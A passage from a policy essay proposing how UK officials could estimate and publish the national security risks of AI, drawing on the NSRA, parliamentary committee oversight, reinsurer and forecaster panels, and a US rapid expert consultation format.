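Where secrecy is necessary, officials could keep the full estimate classified and publish a summary, as they do with the NSRA and the register. The summary could give the direction of change, a broad range and the step of an attack where AI helps most. Outsiders would need some assurance that the summary was fair, and a parliamentary committee could help provide it. The Lords committee read the Official-Sensitive NSRA, used it to check its own conclusions, and advised ministers privately on possible changes. A committee could do the same for AI each year. The summary would also need a fixed publication date, since ministers promised in 2024 to publish the AI risk register and still haven't.

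Outside panels could supply or challenge the estimates. The older NSRA process already had expert groups for cyber and CBRN risks, and forecasters and insurers would add useful experience. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, must price rare disasters even when the record is short. The Royal Geographical Society's *reinsurance approaches to inform the national security risk assessment methodology review* describes a roundtable on what the NSRA could learn from them. Panel members may well disagree, as the biology experts did when their forecasts of an epidemic differed 200-fold. Officials should then publish the spread as well as the median.

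The United States has an assessment format that is fast enough for AI. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) is a "rapid expert consultation" that includes a short chapter on measuring risk and capability and a chapter on how AI affects attack and defence. AISI's network test measured only capability, so a panel could use this format to review the evidence about attackers and defenders each time a much stronger model appears. Regularly scheduled reviews would still be useful. Gideon Henderson, then chief scientific adviser at Britain's environment department, told the Lords committee that continuous assessment is necessary but that, unless it is repeated regularly, "it does not force action".
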